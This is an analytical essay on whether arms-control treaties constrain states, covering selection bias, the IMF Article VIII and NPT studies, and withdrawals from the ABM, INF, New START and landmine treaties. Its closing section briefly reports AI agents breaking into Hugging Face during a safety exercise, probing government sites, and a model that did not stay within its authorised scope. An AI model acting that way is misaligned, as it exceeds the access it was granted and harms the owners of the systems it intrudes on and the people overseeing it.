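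Stigma seems to have worked best on governments that could give up the practice with little loss and wanted something from the states that disapproved. France could test underground, China had an arsenal it considered adequate, and India wanted reactors. Stigma has failed where leaders thought a weapon would help them survive, as Kim did with his nuclear tests and Assad with gas. Treaty membership doesn't remove that temptation. Sudan belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the United States concluded in 2025 that the Sudanese army had used chemical weapons in the country's civil war. Sudan lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Loses OPCW Council Seat Amid Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026).

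Even where stigma has worked, a treaty may not have created it. Australia took France to court over fallout on Australian territory, and would probably have objected even if the 1963 treaty had never existed.

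## Comparing members with non-members: what the statistics show

France, China, India and Syria each had circumstances that few other states share. Comparing all of a treaty's members with all non-members might reveal a more general pattern, but it can also mislead badly. Suppose that 100 states can build a certain weapon, 20 of them want it, and a treaty banning it has no effect on which states build it. Most of the 80 states that don't want the weapon join, since they give up nothing by joining, and most of the 20 that want it stay out. Over the next ten years, 60 percent of the states that want the weapon build it, whether or not they joined, and none of the others do.

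| | Members | Members that build | Non-members | Non-members that build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want the weapon | 5 | 3 (60%) | 15 | 9 (60%) |
| Don't want it | 70 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| All states | 75 | 3 (4%) | 25 | 9 (36%) |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the treaty had reduced the risk by almost nine-tenths. This is a *selection effect*, the error of crediting a treaty with behaviour that comes from the kind of state that joins it. The top row shows the treaty's real effect, but a researcher can't see which governments want a weapon and has to use a visible sign instead, such as whether a state has a hostile neighbour. Suppose that 15 of the 20 states that want the weapon have a hostile neighbour, and so do 30 of the other 80.

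| | Members | Members that build | Non-members | Non-members that build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile neighbour | 30 | 3 (10%) | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| No hostile neighbour | 45 | 0 | 10 | 3 (30%) |

Comparing members with non-members in the same row now leaves a gap of 30 percentage points, close to the original 32, even though the treaty still has no effect. Whether a government has a hostile neighbour indicates something about what it wants, but too little to remove the error.

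Selection can also hide a treaty's effect. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, imagines a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. Only the sick take it, so even a good drug may look useless. The same could happen with treaties when governments press the most worrying states to join, as they pressed Libya and Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Correcting for who joins

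One remedy is *matching*. The researcher pairs each member with a non-member that has similar wealth, alliances, rivals and other recorded traits, drops the states that have no counterpart, and compares the pairs. If there are many traits, the researcher can condense them into a propensity score, the estimated probability that a state with those traits would join. Anyone can read the list of pairs and object to a bad one, but matching removes only the differences that somebody has measured.

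A *selection model* tries to deal with unmeasured differences too. In simplified form, it assumes that

a state joins if a + u > 0

a member breaks the rule if b + e > 0

Here a and b summarise the measured influences on each decision, and u and e stand for all the unmeasured ones. The important quantity is ρ, the correlation between u and e. In the invented example, a secret wish for the weapon lowers u and raises e, so ρ is negative and a plain comparison overstates the treaty's effect. If ρ is positive, a plain comparison understates it.

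Nobody observes u or e, so researchers have to infer ρ from states that act differently from what their measured traits predict. A state that joins although those traits made joining unlikely must have had a strong unmeasured reason. If such states also comply better than their traits would predict, researchers using the model attribute the extra compliance to the unmeasured reason and not the treaty. This inference depends on assumptions about how u and e are distributed. It is also much more reliable if researchers can find something that affects whether a state joins but does not otherwise affect what it does afterwards. A slow ratification procedure might qualify, though a legislature that delays treaties may delay weapons programmes as well.

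A state's record of joining or refusing other treaties may also suggest how willing it already was to join this one. Similarly, two legislators who vote alike on hundreds of bills probably hold similar views, so we can guess one's vote on the next bill from the other's.

### The dispute over Article VIII

Political scientists worked out much of this while debating the effects of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding treaty. Members that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions such as imports. They can't formally withdraw the promise, and the IMF doesn't reward them for making it or punish them for refusing.

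The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in about 26 percent of years, and the others did so in about 76 percent. In the original study, published in 2000, Beth Simmons controlled for economic conditions and still found that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

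Von Stein suspected that much of this was selection, because IMF staff first encourage a country to remove its restrictions and usually urge it to sign the article only after it has done so. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent over roughly the four years before they signed, so they were already behaving like countries that had signed. In her selection model, the unmeasured factors that led countries to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments (ρ = −0.53 for signatories). Once she allowed for this, signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them and had almost no effect after that.

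She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens governments. Signing takes enough political effort to deter those that don't intend to comply, so investors can learn about a government's intentions from its signature, even though signing doesn't change what it will do.

In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. A government that signs in good faith may later face a crisis in which restrictions look tempting. Because it has staked its reputation on the promise, it will try harder to avoid them than an equally sincere government that never signed. On this view, we should expect any meaningful promise to screen, so evidence of screening does not count against constraint.

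They also argued that good behaviour before signing could be an effect of the treaty, because a government may want to be sure it can comply before it commits. Von Stein had anticipated this and pointed out that countries imposed restrictions more often in the years after signing than in the year they signed, which is odd if they were trying to build a reputation. Future signatories had also behaved better than other countries long before they signed. I think she has the stronger case on Article VIII, because the IMF's procedure explains the timing. But their argument is a serious one for arms control, where the Pentagon stopped asking for money for chemical shells before any agreement was in force.

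The statistical part of the reply is more damaging. Simmons and Hopkins reran von Stein's model with ρ fixed at zero, which removes the correction for selection and changes nothing else.

| Estimate | Reduction in the chance of restrictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Simmons's original study | Up to 27 |
| Von Stein's model, corrected for selection | 13 one year after the last restriction, 1 after two years |
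| The same model with the correction switched off | 16 one year after the last restriction, 2 after two years |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matching | 18 in the year of signing, 24 in the year after |

The correction for selection therefore accounts for only about 3 points of the 14-point gap between 27 and 13. Most of the rest comes from technical choices, especially how each model allows for the time since a country last imposed restrictions. These choices also explain why the effect seems to vanish in the second year, since it does so even without the correction. Simmons and Hopkins add that von Stein's method of handling countries that had already signed makes her estimates unreliable no matter how much data she has.

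For their own estimate, they divided the data into six-year periods and looked for countries that signed in the fifth year. They found 66 and compared them with 1,634 periods in which a country did not sign. The non-signing periods had an average propensity score (the estimated probability of signing) of 0.02, against 0.43 for the signatories, so most were useless for comparison. Only 42 to 47 signatories had a good match. To measure political will, which von Stein had treated as unmeasurable, they used signs such as whether a country had opened to foreign capital and joined the world trade system.

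Their result of 24 points has a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 to 43, so it is compatible with both von Stein's 13 and Simmons's 27. Article VIII probably did constrain some governments for a year or two after they dropped their restrictions, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. It is uncertain even though the researchers had about 3,100 yearly observations of a fairly common behaviour that the IMF regularly checked, and no arms treaty offers comparable data.

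### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most statistical work on arms control concerns the NPT, because it has been in force long enough, and enough states joined late, to compare members with non-members. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted 13 earlier quantitative studies of the treaty and the spread of nuclear weapons, according to CSIS. Six found that members were less likely to seek or get the bomb, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. This tally is weak evidence because the studies drew on many of the same countries and most did not try to correct for which states choose to join.

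*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) compares NPT members with non-members from 1970 to 2000. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated each state's preferences from its record on about 280 other treaties. They used these preferences, along with more familiar influences on nuclear decisions, to estimate how likely the state was to have ratified the NPT by a given year. They then paired similar country-years (one country in one year), with one country inside the treaty and the other outside. A member in 1985 might be paired with a non-member in 1978. Finally, they ran a regression on the matched pairs to adjust for remaining differences.

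They estimated that a state outside the treaty had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 1.14 percent for a member. They also found that members were less likely to get the bomb. If the estimates are right, Betts was wrong to call the treaty merely an effect of non-proliferation. The comparison was between states equally willing to join, so a gap caused only by that willingness should have disappeared.

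These studies may not have compared equally willing states, because a government's general readiness to join treaties is not the same as its attitude to nuclear weapons. India has joined the Geneva Protocol and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, but it refused the NPT because it wanted to keep the option of a bomb. A method that judges India by its other treaties may overestimate how willing it was to give up that option, and then attribute to the NPT the difference between India and a member that joins treaties as readily but never wanted a bomb.

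Comparing members with non-members can also mislead because some states changed course before they joined the NPT. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined in 1991. Argentina and Brazil wound down their nuclear rivalry around the same time and joined later in the decade. In yearly data, all three look more dangerous outside the treaty than inside it. The NPT may still deserve some credit, because South Africa's leaders wanted to end their country's isolation and membership was one way to do it. That would be the kind of anticipatory effect that Simmons and Hopkins describe, but the statistics alone can't show whether it occurred.

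The superpowers' efforts to keep their allies from getting the bomb could also have caused part of the gap, if they pressed the same allies to join the treaty. West Germany or Poland would then count as a member that showed restraint, even if its patron had imposed that restraint. CSIS observes that the treaty has outlasted the Cold War by decades, and that France and China joined after the Cold War ended, so superpower pressure can't be the whole reason for the treaty's success. It could still account for much of the difference in the years up to 1990, which make up two-thirds of the period that Fuhrmann and Lupu studied.

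### Is the question answerable at all?

R. Daniel Bressler, who wrote the two CSIS essays on the treaty, considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far, but he doubts that statistics can settle the question. Weapons programmes are secret, so researchers disagree about which states had one and when it began and ended. Programmes are also very rare. A government that pursues a bomb for ten years adds ten country-years to the count, so even a fairly large number of observations may come from only a few decisions. Recoding one or two countries can change a study's conclusion.

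Secrecy probably biases the comparison as well as making it less precise. A member that starts a weapons programme is breaking a treaty and has more reason to hide it than a non-member does, so researchers may miss more programmes among members and overrate the treaty's effect. But international inspectors also look harder at members, and historians know much of what they do about the Iraqi and Libyan programmes partly because inspectors examined what was left of them. I would guess that concealment has the larger effect for programmes that ended early and quietly, but nobody can check this without knowing how many programmes remain undiscovered.

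Bressler's main objection is that governments choose whether to join for reasons they have an incentive to conceal, and more data would not remove this problem. Some never wanted the bomb, and joined to gain nuclear technology and the approval of other countries. Some wanted it, joined reluctantly under pressure from allies, and then found that inspections and the threat of sanctions prevented them from getting it. In other countries, a later government wanted the bomb and regretted that its predecessor had signed, but did not dare to expel the inspectors. The treaty constrained only the last two groups, but all three appear in the data as members without nuclear weapons, and all would say that they had never wanted any.

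A fair test of whether the treaty causes restraint would need states that joined at random, or a second history of the world without the treaty. Bressler therefore thinks this may be what the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call a fundamentally unidentified question, meaning that no available comparison can separate the treaty's effect from that of the factors that accompany it.

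This is right about an exact figure, but we can still narrow the range. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden influence would have to be quite large to overturn their result. We also know things about these countries that are not in the data. Bressler himself thinks the treaty has probably limited the spread of nuclear weapons, mainly because of what its inspections reveal. The inspections have given other governments information that they used to justify sanctions and threats, and no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

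That record is less impressive than it sounds because North Korea left the treaty first. The history of inspections suggests a better test than the average gap between members and non-members. Until 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked that the facilities a state had declared were not making weapons. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, it also began to look for undeclared facilities. In 1997 it approved an additional protocol that gives its inspectors wider powers, which CSIS says 133 countries have adopted. If the treaty works through inspection, it should have restrained members more after these changes, and restrained those that accepted the protocol more than those that did not. However, states choose whether to accept the protocol, so selection would affect that comparison too. An average over 1970 to 2000 combines years of weaker and stronger inspections,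 so it may understate the treaty's current effect.

Even the stronger system missed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar, which Israel bombed in 2007.

### Treaties that seem to cure everything

Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested the statistical methods used in such comparisons. They reran 94 regressions from 16 published studies of subjects such as torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature, adding only a variable for membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor. This variable served as a placebo, since trade rules should have little to do with torture. A sound method would find it significant only by chance, or about one time in ten at the threshold they used.

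"Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?", by Chaudoin and colleagues, found that membership in the World Trade Organization had a statistically significant effect in about a third of tests on outcomes it should have little or no influence on. Membership appeared to reduce torture and to lengthen people's lives by about 2 percent. Because trade might conceivably cause some of these effects, the paper repeated the tests with a treaty on trade in endangered species, which affects a tiny share of world commerce. The rate of false positives fell only to 27 percent. That treaty seemed to reduce infant mortality by 8 percent and the risk of political instability by 43 percent.

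The usual remedies helped little.

| Method | WTO: share of significant results | Endangered species treaty: share of significant results |
|---|---|---|
| As originally published | 34% | 27% |
| Comparing each country only with itself over time | 29% | 36% |
| Matching | 31% | 22% |
| Allowing each country its own trend | 17% | 26% |
| Expected by chance | 10% | 10% |

Matching removed 14 of the false alarms about the WTO but created 12 new ones, and it did no better when the matched countries resembled each other more closely. Chaudoin and colleagues explain that countries differ in several hidden ways, some permanent and some changing, and that correcting for one kind of difference can worsen the error from another.

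We can work out roughly what this means for a study like Fuhrmann and Lupu's. Suppose that before reading it we thought it equally likely that the NPT constrains states and that it doesn't. Suppose also that a study of this kind would detect a real effect 80 percent of the time. If it raised a false alarm only 10 percent of the time, a significant result should raise our confidence to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

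Chaudoin and colleagues found that matching gave false alarms 31 percent of the time. At that rate, if a treaty is as likely as not to have an effect and the study would detect a real effect 80 percent of the time, the probability that a significant result reflects a real effect is 0.72. It falls to 0.62 if the small number of nuclear programmes means that the study would detect a real effect only half of the time. A stricter threshold for significance would help little, because 25 of the 94 original WTO regressions still gave a false alarm at a threshold of one in a hundred.

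These figures are only illustrative, because the 94 regressions come from 16 studies and so are not independent, and more than half of the studies produced no false alarms. Fuhrmann and Lupu also went beyond ordinary matching, since their estimate of each state's preferences was meant to capture the hidden willingness that biases such comparisons. Still, their finding should shift our view of the NPT only moderately. The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size, since we might see a sixfold difference if the treaty halved or quartered the risk and selection accounted for the rest.

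Chaudoin and colleagues recommend the kind of check that Fuhrmann and Lupu made, estimating how strong a hidden influence would have to be to explain the result away. They warn that whether such an influence seems plausible depends on which measured influence it is compared with. A hidden influence twice as strong as a country's income may be easy to imagine if income hardly affects who joins, but very hard if income matters a great deal. For the NPT, the natural comparison would be with a state's security threats and alliances.

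### A review across all fields

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt to answer the question. It covers 224 studies of treaties on subjects from the environment to security, and pools the 82 of higher quality. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, lists security among the five fields in which the review found no measurable progress.

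This conflicts with Fuhrmann and Lupu less directly than it seems to. The average effect of security treaties can be close to zero even if one of them works well, and studies may find no measurable effect only because they were too few or too noisy to detect one. The treaties studied are also an unusual sample. York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) puts the number of existing treaties at more than 250,000, and scholars study the famous ones that have good data.

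Pooling studies doesn't remove their selection effects, either. If the states that join are already willing to comply and the studies don't allow for this, the true effects are even smaller than the review suggests. If governments push badly behaved states to join, as they sometimes do with human rights treaties, the true effects are larger. The same caution applies to the success of trade and finance treaties, because that group includes Article VIII, and the IMF chose its signatories with some care.

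Among the treaty features that negotiators can choose, the review found that only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's governing bodies, was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman report that arrangements for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. This agrees with Downs and colleagues, who argued that deep cooperation needs punishment, and fits less well with Keohane's view that agreements work largely by providing information. But the comparison of treaties with and without enforcement also has a selection problem. Governments may accept sanctions mainly in fields such as trade, where they already want the agreement to work and can easily retaliate. And in arms control, transparency and enforcement are hard to separate, because other governments use what the inspectors report to decide when to impose sanctions outside the treaty.

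Hoffman and colleagues also found that the treaties that worked seemed to do so more through socialisation and shared norms than through slow legal processes. This fits an explanation based on stigma better than one in which laws and agencies gradually constrain a government. However, few of the studies they pooled can have examined the inner workings of a weapons ministry.

### How much carries over to chemical and biological weapons

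The results for Article VIII are the least applicable to arms control. Investors quickly notice when a country restricts payments and can take their money elsewhere, so damage to its reputation has immediate consequences. A secret weapons laboratory provokes no such reaction until someone discovers it. The logic of the Article VIII debate still applies to arms control, in particular the point that evidence that a treaty screens its members does not settle whether it also constrains them.

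Like the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention has a standing inspectorate, covers technology with large civilian uses, and puts non-members at a disadvantage, since its members may not sell them certain chemicals. If inspection explains much of the NPT's effect, the convention should have a similar effect, at least on arsenals large enough for inspectors to find. But this would be almost impossible to test statistically, because only four states remain outside the convention, and latecomers such as Libya and Syria joined under pressure that would itself have changed their behaviour.

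The estimate for the NPT is probably a poor guide to the effect of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, offers members few rewards, and bans a weapon that most governments did not want. When few governments want a weapon, a ban can stop only a few from pursuing it. If only 1 percent of states would pursue biological weapons in a given year without a ban, and the ban reduced that risk by the same proportion as Fuhrmann and Lupu estimate for the NPT, it would prevent pursuit in about 8 of every 1,000 country-years, compared with 55 for the NPT.

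Researchers would also struggle to count biological weapons programmes. A nuclear programme needs uranium or plutonium and usually large plants, while a state can hide a biological programme in a vaccine factory. A dataset compiled in 1985 from what governments admitted would have omitted the Soviet biological programme.

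## Watching what states do when a treaty ends

Members of a treaty differ from non-members in ways that no dataset fully records. When a treaty ends, we can instead compare how the same state behaves with the obligation and, a few years later, without it. Members should carry on as before if the treaty only codified what they wanted, but should soon start doing what it forbade if it had held them back.

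The main objection is that states choose when to leave. A government usually withdraws because it has come to want the weapon, so what it builds afterwards may be due more to that change of mind than to the end of the treaty. States that still have no use for the weapon stay in, so the behavior of those that leave is a poor guide to how the rest would act without the treaty.

Newly wanting a banned weapon doesn't explain why a government bothers to leave the treaty. If the treaty didn't restrain it, the government could have built the weapon as soon as it wanted to. The time between wanting the weapon and first doing something the treaty forbade, minus the time the engineers needed anyway, is therefore a rough measure of the restraint the treaty caused. This measure misses cases where the treaty kept a government from wanting the weapon at all.

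### Missile defence after 2002

From 1974 the ABM Treaty let each side defend one site with up to 100 interceptors. The United States finished its site in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it the next year. For a quarter of a century it had no working defence against long-range missiles, although the treaty allowed one. The treaty added little restraint in those years because cost and technical doubts were already keeping the United States from deploying a defence.

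In August 1998 North Korea tested a long-range missile, and in July 1999 President Clinton signed a law committing the United States to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned defences of the whole country. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, writes in a 2021 paper for CSBA, a Washington defence institute, that Clinton tried and failed to amend the treaty to permit a limited system. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001.

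The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended on 13 June 2002. Two days later, the United States began work on interceptor silos at Fort Greely in Alaska, a site the treaty did not allow. The first interceptor was installed in July 2004, and by the end of 2017 the country had 44 in Alaska and California. It also developed ship-based interceptors, which the treaty had also forbidden, and in November 2020 one of them destroyed a mock intercontinental missile.

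The treaty therefore delayed this programme by three years at most, and probably by less, since Clinton had put off the decision to deploy in September 2000 partly because two of the three interception tests had failed. The one clear instance of restraint came in October 2001, when the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, postponed several tests because they might have violated the treaty, though he wanted to be rid of it and so had reason to publicise the inconvenience.

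Forty-four interceptors are also fewer than the 100 the treaty permitted, so something other than the treaty limited the number after 2002. Michaela Dodge, a critic of arms control who spoke at the symposium Trachtenberg moderated, complains that American missile defences remain inadequate almost 25 years after the withdrawal. She thinks the belief that vulnerability is stabilising outlived the treaty and is to blame. Cost and technical difficulty are at least as likely to be the reason. Russia was freed from the same limits on the same day, but kept its single site around Moscow, with about 68 interceptors.

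The treaty's supporters had expected its end to set off a race in offensive missiles, but in May 2002, during the American notice period, Bush and President Putin signed a new treaty to cut deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 on each side. However, Russia also declared itself free of START II, which had never entered into force but would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as his answer to the American withdrawal. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) attributes Russia's modernisation partly to fear of American missile defences, along with its wish for parity and prestige and the weakness of its conventional forces. If so, some of the treaty's effect was on Russia's plans, and that effect took more than a decade to show.

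### Russia breaks the INF Treaty and the United States leaves it

Russia wanted to leave the INF Treaty long before it ended. China, Pakistan and other countries were building land-based missiles that only Washington and Moscow had given up. According to CSBA, the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, objected so strongly to this in 2005 that the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, joked that the United States would leave if Russia left first. In 2007 Ivanov told Rumsfeld's successor, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted such missiles in its south and east. Gates replied that the United States would not support discarding the treaty. The two governments then tried to get other countries to join it, but none would.

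Russia could have left the treaty with six months' notice, but around 2008 it apparently decided to secretly develop a banned missile, the 9M729. The Obama administration accused Russia of a violation in 2014, which Russia denied. The treaty had thus restrained Russia for perhaps three years after Russian ministers began complaining about it. It still affected Russian conduct after that, since Moscow wanted to avoid the consequences of withdrawing openly. But violating the treaty in secret also had an advantage over withdrawing, because the United States remained bound by it.

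The United States spent more than five years trying to bring Russia back into compliance with the INF Treaty. In December 2017 Congress authorised research on an American missile of the banned type, since the treaty allowed research but not flight tests. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. On 18 August the Pentagon launched a cruise missile from the ground on San Nicolas Island, off California, and it flew more than 500 kilometres.

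The missile the Pentagon tested sixteen days after the treaty ended was not a new design but a version of the Tomahawk, which its ships had carried for decades. The treaty had barred the United States only from basing missiles of this range on land, which probably made it easier to stay in. Deployment took longer. The army first sent a launcher for such missiles abroad in April 2024, to the Philippines.

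This is good evidence that the treaty constrained the United States in its last years, but weaker evidence that it did so in the two decades after the Cold War, when American generals showed little interest in these weapons. The United States came to want them because of China's missiles and Russia's breach, and the treaty then restrained it for about two years.

Debris found in Ukraine in early 2026 confirmed that Russia had fired the 9M729 there, according to Kristensen and colleagues. After 2019, Russia had promised not to deploy land-based missiles of this range unless the United States did, but it dropped that promise in August 2025.

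### New START runs out

The end of New START is a better test in one respect, because neither government picked the date. The treaty took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years and allowed one five-year extension, which both sides used, according to TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026). It was therefore going to end on 5 February 2026 whatever they wanted by then, although they did choose not to replace it.

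New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, long before the limits ended, and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. Russia stopped sending data and the United States did the same in response, though both said they would keep to the limits.

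If inspections had been keeping Russia within the limits, it should have begun to exceed those limits after the inspectors left. The State Department reported that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, although it may have gone slightly over for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that the United States reached this judgement using satellites and other remote sensors. These still worked without inspections, so Russia could not have hidden a large breach for long.

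In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for one more year if the United States did the same. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but Washington had sent no formal answer when the treaty expired (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. The American position was less definite. Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, rejected the offer and called New START a bad deal. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), his superior, Thomas DiNanno, said that extending the treaty would not have benefited the United States even if that had been legally possible, and that the country had reserve warheads that the president could order into use.

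The best public estimates of the American and Russian nuclear arsenals come from Kristensen and colleagues. Their figures for the American arsenal, which appear in a Russian summary, Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год* (2026), are for February 2026, and those for the Russian arsenal are for March.

| Strategic warheads | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| On ballistic missiles | about 1,370 | about 1,596 |
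| At bomber bases | about 300 | about 200 |

The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, whatever was stored nearby, so it left out most of the second row. The Russian figure in the first row is slightly above 1,550, but Kristensen and colleagues judge that Russia still appears to be below the limits. The estimate was made without inspections or official data, so a difference of 3 percent means little.

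The United States and Russia could each add hundreds of warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could add up to 400 to its land-based missiles, which would take years, and realistically 400 to 500 to its submarines, which would take many months. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Bombers could be loaded fastest, within days or weeks, but loading them would not have broken the treaty's limits, so an early effect of the treaty's end would be more likely to appear on submarines.

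In August 2026 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the Americans were ready to exceed the old limits "at any moment", according to Interfax. This implies that, as far as Moscow knew, they had not yet done so. TASS's *Russia open to dialogue on stabilizing strategic stability* reports that he said in the same interview that the present lack of predictability would have been avoided if the Americans had accepted Putin's offer. In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents made a declaration in Shenzhen, but it set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

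Little has visibly changed so far since New START lapsed, much as Russia did not test after revoking its ratification of the test ban. We would expect this if New START had only codified the two sides' plans, but the treaty also helped shape those plans. The Federation of American Scientists writes that both countries designed their current modernisation on the assumption that neither would exceed New START levels. A government that has ordered missiles and submarines to fit a limit can't quickly build beyond it, particularly when its programmes are late, as they are in both countries. The treaty's effect may therefore continue for several years after its expiry.

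There are also signs that Americans were waiting for New START to end. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the navy had closed to comply with the treaty. The money was for work after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty expired. The air force has estimated that another reversal, restoring nuclear weapons to some of its B-52 bombers, would cost only $4.5 million (Albon 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). New START never banned multiple warheads, so the March 2026 test flight of a land-based missile with more than one re-entry vehicle, described in Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*, is not a third sign.

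### Five neighbours of Russia leave the landmine ban

The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention of 1997 bans its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring mines that a person sets off by stepping on them. Russia, China and the United States never joined. Finland and Poland held back for years because they wanted mines to defend their borders, then joined in 2012, and each destroyed about a million mines. The treaty was deep for them because they gave up a weapon that their most likely enemy kept.

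In March and April 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland announced that they would leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia. Their withdrawals took effect between 27 December 2025 and 20 February 2026. In July 2025, officials in Finland and Lithuania said they expected to start making mines in 2026. Poland announced in December 2025 that it would produce them for the first time since the Cold War and could lay them along its eastern border. When Estonia announced its decision to leave, it said it had no plans to make, store or use them.

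These plans are mostly for stockpiles of mines that armies would lay if an attack seemed close, so the mine ban treaty could have made a difference even if the border remains unmined. Factories and depots are better evidence of its effect. Estonia may have left mainly to keep the option open and to stand with its neighbours. The governments announced their withdrawals three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, which suggests that the treaty, or the stigma attached to mines, delayed them. It is hard to tell how long, because they also needed time to learn from the war how useful mines still were. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty.

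### Leaving before acting, and leaving under threat

All these governments except Russia's left the treaty, or let it expire, before doing what it forbade. Work in Alaska began two days after the ABM Treaty ended. The Pentagon waited until after 2 August 2019, and Finland and Poland announced that production would begin after their exits. Treaties with no force would not have shaped this timing. Susan Koch concluded from her four cases of cheating that authoritarian governments are more prone to break treaties, because they are secretive and answer only to themselves. Russia's conduct over the INF Treaty fits her view. Democracies may wait partly because they fear being caught, which is one of the ways a treaty works.

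The same cases also show that a treaty does little to restrain a government that feels threatened. North Korean missiles, Russian cheating and the war in Ukraine each led states to leave within a few years. The treaties affected how and when governments acted, but didn't stop any that had made up their minds. A delay of a few years can still be valuable if the threat passes or a rival uses the time to change course.

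Notice periods add little to this delay. The ABM, INF and landmine treaties set a notice period of six months and New START set one of three, but interceptors and missiles take years to build. Notice mostly gives other states time to react. In February 2019 the United States said it would stay in the INF Treaty if Russia destroyed its banned missiles within the six-month notice period, but Russia did not.

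The landmine ban has a stricter withdrawal rule. If a state is at war when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal doesn't take effect until the war ends. Ukraine, a member, therefore can't lawfully leave while it is fighting. The rule was meant to keep the ban in force when it mattered most, but it also gives a state that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

Losing the right to inspect a rival could hurt a government much more than waiting. But the United States lost almost no inspection rights when these treaties ended. The ABM Treaty had no inspectors, the INF Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and New START's had been suspended for almost six years. Charles Richard, a former commander of American nuclear forces, told senators in February 2026 that he would not recommend even a one-year extension without verification, according to the Washington Examiner's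 *Farewell to arms control*. Russia had closed its bases to inspectors, which removed one of the main American reasons to stay in New START.

A state that left the Chemical Weapons Convention would give up more, because it would lose its part in a working inspection system and its access to certain chemicals. No state has ever withdrawn, though few members now want chemical weapons.

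## What the answer implies for an international AI agreement

No treaty yet limits how powerful an artificial intelligence (AI) system a state or company may build. If treaties only codify restraint, the first such treaty will probably require no more restraint than already exists. Restraint was greater in 2026 than before, but most of it came from companies.

### The companies' pauses

During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on models from the American company OpenAI, according to the broadcaster VOA. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). It announced a wider pause in September (AP, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest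 Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). Reuters then reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

At the end of August, its rival Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some riskier training for several weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January 2027. The company wanted time to protect its model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) and to make its models follow their intended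 principles more closely. Smaller research projects continued.

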